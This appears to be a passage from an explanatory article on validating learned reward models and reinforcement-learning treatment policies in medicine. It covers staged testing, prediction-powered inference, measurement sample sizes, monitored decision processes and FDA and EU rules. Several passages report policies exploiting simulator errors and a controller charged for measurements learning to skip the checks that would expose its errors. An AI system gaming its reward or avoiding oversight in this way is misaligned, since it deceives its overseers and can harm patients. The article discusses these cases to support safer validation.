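Testing the predictions on held-out data is the easiest check, and it can rule out a poor model before anyone trains a policy on it. Developers should hold out whole patients, and preferably a later period or another hospital, because random splits hide differences between hospitals and changes in practice over time. They should also report the error separately for the cases with the highest predicted rewards, because training will push the policy towards those cases.

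A model can pass this test and still fail in the states that a new policy reaches. Zhao therefore recommends checking predictions along the trajectories relevant to the policy. Developers can search old records for patients whose treatment happened to follow the policy, measure the prediction error for those patients, and report the share of the policy's decisions that have no close match. If there are few matches, the error under the new policy is unknown. Liu and colleagues say developers should also judge whole trajectories rather than single time points, and check that the model's uncertainty grows when a rollout gets longer or information is missing.

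The next step is a closed-loop test in a simulator, where the policy's own actions determine which situations it encounters and small errors can build up. This simulator needs different equations from the one used in training, or at least different data and a different design, because otherwise it may share the errors that the policy learned to exploit. The test is needed even when forecasting error is low, since in the tokamak study the most accurate simulator did not produce the longest-lasting controller. Developers can also use the simulator to test the policy with corrupted data, staff shortages and altered reward weights, and to find the conditions under which it is no longer acceptable.

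In silent running, the policy receives live data and recommends actions, but nobody carries them out. This shows how the policy handles late, missing or noisy inputs, and clinicians can spot dangerous doses before a patient receives one. However, patients still get the treatment their doctors choose, so the measurements only test predictions for that treatment. If the policy recommends 12 units of insulin and the doctor gives 8, the next glucose measurement tests the model's prediction for 8 units, and the prediction for 12 remains untested.

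Testing the prediction for 12 requires a trial. It should start with few patients, a narrow range of doses and a fallback, such as returning to the clinician's dose. The trigger for the fallback must not depend on the reward model, because a wrongly high predicted reward would not set it off. A reading from a separate glucose meter could trigger it instead. Developers should test the fallback too, since on DIII-D a limit meant to protect the plasma's performance stopped a controller from cutting power further.

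RL-DITR went through several of these stages, but its trial did not include a control group, such as patients randomly assigned to usual care instead of the policy. For low-risk actions such as phone reminders, researchers can run a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each decision so that every participant provides many comparisons. Zhao also asks researchers to specify when clinicians can override the policy and how the analysis will treat overrides, because the trial tests the doctor and the policy together.

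After a policy is released, patients, staff and equipment change, and the policy itself changes what goes into the records. Zhao recommends monitoring actions, outcomes in subgroups, overrides and data quality, and reviewing or withdrawing the policy if they drift. Developers should also take real measurements on a fixed schedule, even if no one suspects a problem. Repeated checks need a stricter threshold than a single check, because twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong.

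### Where the ladder is thin

Most of the studies in Zhao's review rely on weaker forms of evidence. Research on acute care typically compares estimated returns using records from one or two intensive care databases. Studies of phone-based health programmes randomise more often, but frequently measure a short-term behaviour instead of lasting health. Studies of hospital operations use detailed simulators that may leave out how the organisation would respond.

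The ladder is an untested proposal based on a selective narrative review. It has no pass marks, such as the largest acceptable prediction error or the number of cases to measure. Zhao names silent trials as a form of evidence but doesn't say how long one should run or which results should end a project.

Zhao also proposes giving each study an "evidence card" that states the study's assumptions, the policies its developers rejected and the highest rung it reached. The card would make it harder to mistake a simulation result for clinical validation, though it would not add any evidence.

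### Correcting many predictions with a few measurements

Suppose developers have predicted rewards for 10,000 patient-hours and can afford to measure the real reward in 200 more. They could trust the average prediction, which may be biased, or use only the 200 measurements, which gives a less precise answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two:

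estimate = average prediction over the N unmeasured cases + average of (measurement − prediction) over the n measured cases

The second term estimates how far off the predictions are on average, and adding it removes the bias. The method works with any prediction model, however poor, provided the model didn't learn from these cases. Because the two averages come from separate cases, their variances add up:

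variance = (variance of the predictions) / N + (variance of the prediction errors) / n

Suppose 10,000 predicted rewards average 80 points, and 200 measured rewards are on average 12 points lower than predicted. The corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 25 and the errors have a standard deviation of 20, the variance of the estimate is 625/10,000 + 400/200 = 2.06. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate, which gives 68 ± 2.8.

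If the errors are unrelated to the predictions, the real rewards have a standard deviation of 32, and the 200 measurements alone would give an interval of ± 4.4. Matching the combined method's interval without predictions would take about 500 measurements. Nearly all the uncertainty in the combined method comes from the small measured sample, so another million predictions would hardly narrow its interval.

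*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how much predictions reduce the number of measurements needed. When predictions greatly outnumber measurements, the reduction is a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between predictions and measurements. In the example, R² is 0.61, so the developers need about 40% as many measurements as they would without predictions.

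Very poor predictions can make the estimate worse. If the predictions are unrelated to the real rewards but vary just as much, their errors have twice the variance of the rewards, and the developers would get a better estimate by ignoring the predictions. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting the predictions' weight, which can fall to zero.

Developers sometimes have so few measurements that they need the same ones to train the model and to check it. Testing a model on its own training data makes its errors look too small. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this by dividing the measured cases into groups and checking each group with a model trained on the others. They found this consistently more powerful than setting aside one part of the data for training.

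Rewards from a learned simulator need a different method because the simulator also predicts the states, so there is no real patient to measure. *PERRY* (2025) adapts the idea to compute confidence intervals for the performance of policies evaluated partly on synthetic trajectories.

The correction applies only to the average, so it shows that the predicted rewards are 12 points too high overall but not which actions the model overrates. It also doesn't change a policy already trained on the original predictions.

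### How many measurements are enough

The number of measurements needed to detect a bias depends on how large the bias is compared with the spread of the prediction errors:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of the errors / bias]²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the bias if it exists. Detecting a bias of 0.2 standard deviations, which is 4 points in the glucose example, takes n = (2.80/0.2)², or about 196 cases. Detecting half that bias takes four times as many, about 785, and detecting a bias of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 31.

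A test with 80% power misses one real bias in five, so the developers should report the confidence interval as well as whether the test raised an alarm. With 196 cases, the interval extends 0.14 standard deviations on either side of the measured bias. For monthly checks, a significance threshold of 0.4% would reduce the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but each check would then need about 346 cases.

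These figures assume independent cases. Ten readings from one patient contain less information than one reading from each of ten patients, because a model whose predictions are wrong for a patient in the morning will probably still be wrong for them in the afternoon. If errors for the same patient have a correlation of 0.3, taking ten readings per patient multiplies the required number of readings by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The developers would then need about 725 readings from 73 patients.

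### Measuring the new policy's own cases at random

The average error in the measured cases estimates the bias only for the population those cases came from. In the earlier drug example, the reward model without information about severity was accurate only until doctors stopped giving the drug. Even a million measurements under the doctors' policy would not have revealed its error, so the developers must measure patients treated under the new policy. If they retrain the policy, they need a new sample, because the retrained policy may reach different states.

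Staff shouldn't choose which of the new policy's cases to measure. Suppose the model overrates the reward by 40 points in the 10% of patients who worry the nurses and is correct for everyone else. The true average bias is 4 points, but if half the measurements come from the patients who worry the nurses, the measured bias will be 20. Leaving out patients who are too ill for the test would instead make the model look better than it is.

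Random selection avoids both problems. Patients need not all have the same chance of being selected, as long as the developers know each patient's chance. They could measure every patient who worries them and a random tenth of the others, then count each measured patient in the second group ten times. This works like importance weighting in off-policy evaluation, but the developers know the weights exactly because they set the chances themselves.

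### Why rare harms need far more cases

An average over 196 cases can look fine even if the policy occasionally causes serious harm. If none of those 196 patients has a severe glucose low, the true risk could still be as high as 1.5%. For a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, a study needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. A trial needs about 23,500 patients in each arm to show that a policy doubles such a risk, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

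Predictions help little when the harmful event is rare. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate R² for a yes-or-no outcome from its frequency and the model's accuracy. Suppose a model catches 90% of harmful events and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. If half of all patients suffer the event, R² is about 0.80, and the predictions reduce the measurements needed by four-fifths. If only one patient in 1,000 suffers it, R² is 0.07, because false alarms outnumber real events by about ten to one.

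Developers can't rely on a small random sample to rule out rare harms. They also need to record every severe event in all patients and limit the actions that could cause one.

### Choosing which rewards to measure for training

Measurements can also improve the reward model, and for that purpose random selection is wasteful. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, start with a fixed set of recorded states and actions and choose which ones should receive a real reward. They prove, for a simplified class of problems, that the learned policy's loss compared with the best policy has a limit of this form:

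loss ≤ (term fixed by the recorded transitions) + 2α / (1 − γ) × √(average squared uncertainty about rewards)

The average is over the states and actions that the best policy would visit, and α is a confidence factor. More reward measurements can't reduce the first term, which depends on what the records cover. They reduce the second term most when they reduce uncertainty about the rewards for states and actions that a good policy would visit.

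The method, called SURE, uses the current policy as a guide because nobody knows the best one in advance. It finds the recorded steps that currently look most valuable and scores each candidate for measurement by how readily it leads to those steps. It multiplies this score by a measure of the model's uncertainty, requests the real reward for the candidate with the highest product, and retrains.

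In two-room and maze navigation and a simulated running robot, SURE had to measure rewards in only 0.15% to 3.17% of states to reach 95% of the return achieved by measuring every reward. In the large maze, it needed to measure 0.15% of states. Choosing states by uncertainty alone required measuring 2.79%, because many uncertain states were irrelevant to reaching the goal. In the running task, SURE needed to measure 0.71% of states, compared with 4.10% when choosing only states that led to valuable ones.

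The simulators could supply the reward for any recorded step on request. A hospital can't measure a patient's glucose from last year, although it may be able to test a stored blood sample or ask an expert to review a case. Rewards chosen in this way also aren't a random sample, so developers shouldn't use the average prediction error on them to estimate the model's bias, which requires separate random measurements.

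### Letting the controller pay for measurements

A controller can also learn when a measurement is worth making. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a controller that sees a reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty. The controller tries to maximise total reward, including rewards it never sees, minus the total penalties. In principle, it should accept the penalty whenever the information is worth more than the penalty.

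The value of another measurement is difficult to calculate. One more measurement rarely changes which treatment looks best, so a controller that considers only the next one will value it at almost nothing and stop too soon. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many measurements in a row it would take for the second-best treatment to catch up with the best. The controller measures if the total cost of those measurements is lower than an adjustable multiple of the loss it expects from committing to the treatment that currently looks best.

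For example, suppose 20 measurements could change the choice and each deducts 2 points, for a total of 40. With the factor set to 1, the controller keeps measuring if the expected loss from committing now is 100 points over its remaining decisions, because 40 is less than 100. If it has so few decisions left that the expected loss is 30 points, it stops measuring.

In the simplest version of the problem, where the controller repeatedly chooses among the same few options, the best strategy is to measure rewards for a while and then stop permanently. Once the controller stops measuring, it learns nothing new, and it has fewer decisions left that a later measurement could improve. This reasoning assumes that the rewards of each option never change. In medicine, new patients arrive and sensors age, so developers should not let a controller stop measuring altogether. Krueger and colleagues also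 assume that rewards arrive without delay, which excludes most outcomes that matter to patients.

*Monitored Markov decision processes* extends the idea to cases where rewards are visible only under certain conditions. In its model, the environment produces the true reward, and a monitor determines whether the controller sees it. The controller's actions can affect both the environment and the monitor, and it aims to maximize all rewards, including those it doesn't see.

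Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with their plant-watering robot, which could request to see its reward for a penalty of 0.2 points per step. With a reward model, the robot learned to water well and soon stopped making requests. A version that treated unseen rewards as zero kept making them constantly, and one that learned only from visible rewards made one whenever it watered a plant.

Many learning methods explore optimistically, by trying actions that might turn out well. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) shows how this fails when the controller has to press a button to see its rewards and is penalized for pressing it. Pressing the button never earns a reward, so an optimistic controller doesn't press it. It collects a nearby small coin and never learns that walking to a larger one would earn more. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead has the controller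 learn how the monitor, which determines when rewards are visible, works, so that it can plan which rewards to observe.

Some rewards may never be visible, like the penalty for watering cacti in the unmonitored half of a robot's room. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a problem unsolvable if no single policy is best for every reward function that fits what the controller can see. To make the policy cautious, they trained 500 reward models on the monitored half, repeatedly drew ten, and improved the policy using the one or five that predicted the lowest reward for it. The cautious policy watered familiar plants slightly more than the ordinary policy did, but it gave about 80% less water to the unfamiliar plant that the ordinary policy watered most. In this experiment, the monitored half contained cacti, so the models had learned that watering some plants is harmful. Without such examples, all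 500 could make the same mistake.

Deducting the cost of measurements from a controller's reward also gives it an incentive to avoid them. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), the controller loses reward each time it measures its state, and during training it shifts towards using its own estimates because this increases its net reward. This saves money if the estimates are right, but if a model is confidently wrong, the controller has no incentive to take the measurement that would expose the error. Developers should therefore run the random checks independently of the controller and leave their cost out of its reward.

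### Re-zeroing an inferred reading

Refineries and chemical plants faced a similar problem long before learned controllers. A laboratory may take hours to determine the composition of a product, but operators need a value every minute. They calculate one from temperatures, pressures and flows, and correct it whenever a laboratory result arrives:

new offset = old offset + K × (laboratory result − corrected reading when the sample was taken)

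K is a number between 0 and 1. If the reading was 4.0% when the operator took the sample and the laboratory finds 4.6%, a K of 0.3 raises later readings by 0.18 percentage points. After five such samples, the gap has shrunk from 0.6 percentage points to about 0.1. A K of 1 would close the gap at once but would add the full laboratory error to the reading each time. With K at 0.3, independent laboratory errors make the offset vary 42% as much as a single laboratory result does.

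An operator has to compare the laboratory result with the reading from the moment of sampling. If the operator uses the current reading instead, any real change in the process since sampling will look like an error.

Re-zeroing corrects a constant error but not a wrong slope. Suppose a reading is correct at 4% but changes only half as much as the true value, so it shows 5% when the true value is 6%. If an operator re-zeroes it at 6%, it will then show 5% when the true value is 4%.

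Whether developers re-zero the sensor reading or the reward can affect what a controller learns. Adding the same number to every reward makes the reported score more accurate but does not change the ranking of policies when episode length is fixed. Correcting the sensor reading can change which policy is best. If a glucose sensor reads 60 mg/dL too low, adding 60 to the reading before applying GUIDE's formula gives the correct reward at every glucose level. If developers add a constant to the reward instead, the reward will still be highest at a true glucose of 185 mg/dL.

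If the error depends on the action, neither correction is enough. For example, if a reward model overrates large doses, developers have to collect measurements after large doses and retrain the model.

### What regulators require and what they recommend

In the United States, much of the specific advice on closed-loop medical devices is voluntary. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that automatically adjust a treatment in response to a sensor, including insulin pumps and systems that control blood pressure. It discusses hazards from the patient, the device and the user, including automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine without checking. It also describes animal tests, fully virtual tests and tests that connect real hardware to a simulation.

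The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. It advises manufacturers to use the agency's feedback process to discuss the design and test plan of a learned control algorithm before they formally apply. It warns that implanted devices such as brain stimulators may raise issues it doesn't cover. Manufacturers can take a different approach if they meet the underlying laws and regulations.

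The FDA's quality system rule is legally binding, and since 2 February 2026 it has incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical device manufacturers. The rule governs how a company designs and makes its devices, but it doesn't set an acceptable error for a predicted reward.

A simulator used as evidence for a device may fall under the FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which recommends judging a model's credibility in light of the risks involved. The guidance applies to models based on physics or known mechanisms. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, it does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. The UVA/Padova simulator, with its hand-written physiology, would therefore fit the guidance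 much better than GUIDE's learned simulator, although the learned one needs checking more.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers a device's whole life, including monitoring after release. The guidance only makes recommendations, but a law Congress passed in 2022 lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" for future updates. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. This could cover retraining a controller, as long as each update stays within the plan.

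The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which is binding law, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device law puts closed-loop treatment systems in its highest risk class, so most of the controllers described here would be high-risk under the Act if companies sold them as medical devices. The Act requires risk management, suitable data, automatic logs, human oversight, appropriate accuracy and a plan for monitoring after release. The version adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as August 2028.

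If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, the Act requires its developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. A controller that retrains on its own predicted rewards runs that risk. The Act doesn't specify how many real measurements to take, so the manufacturer has to choose a number and justify it.
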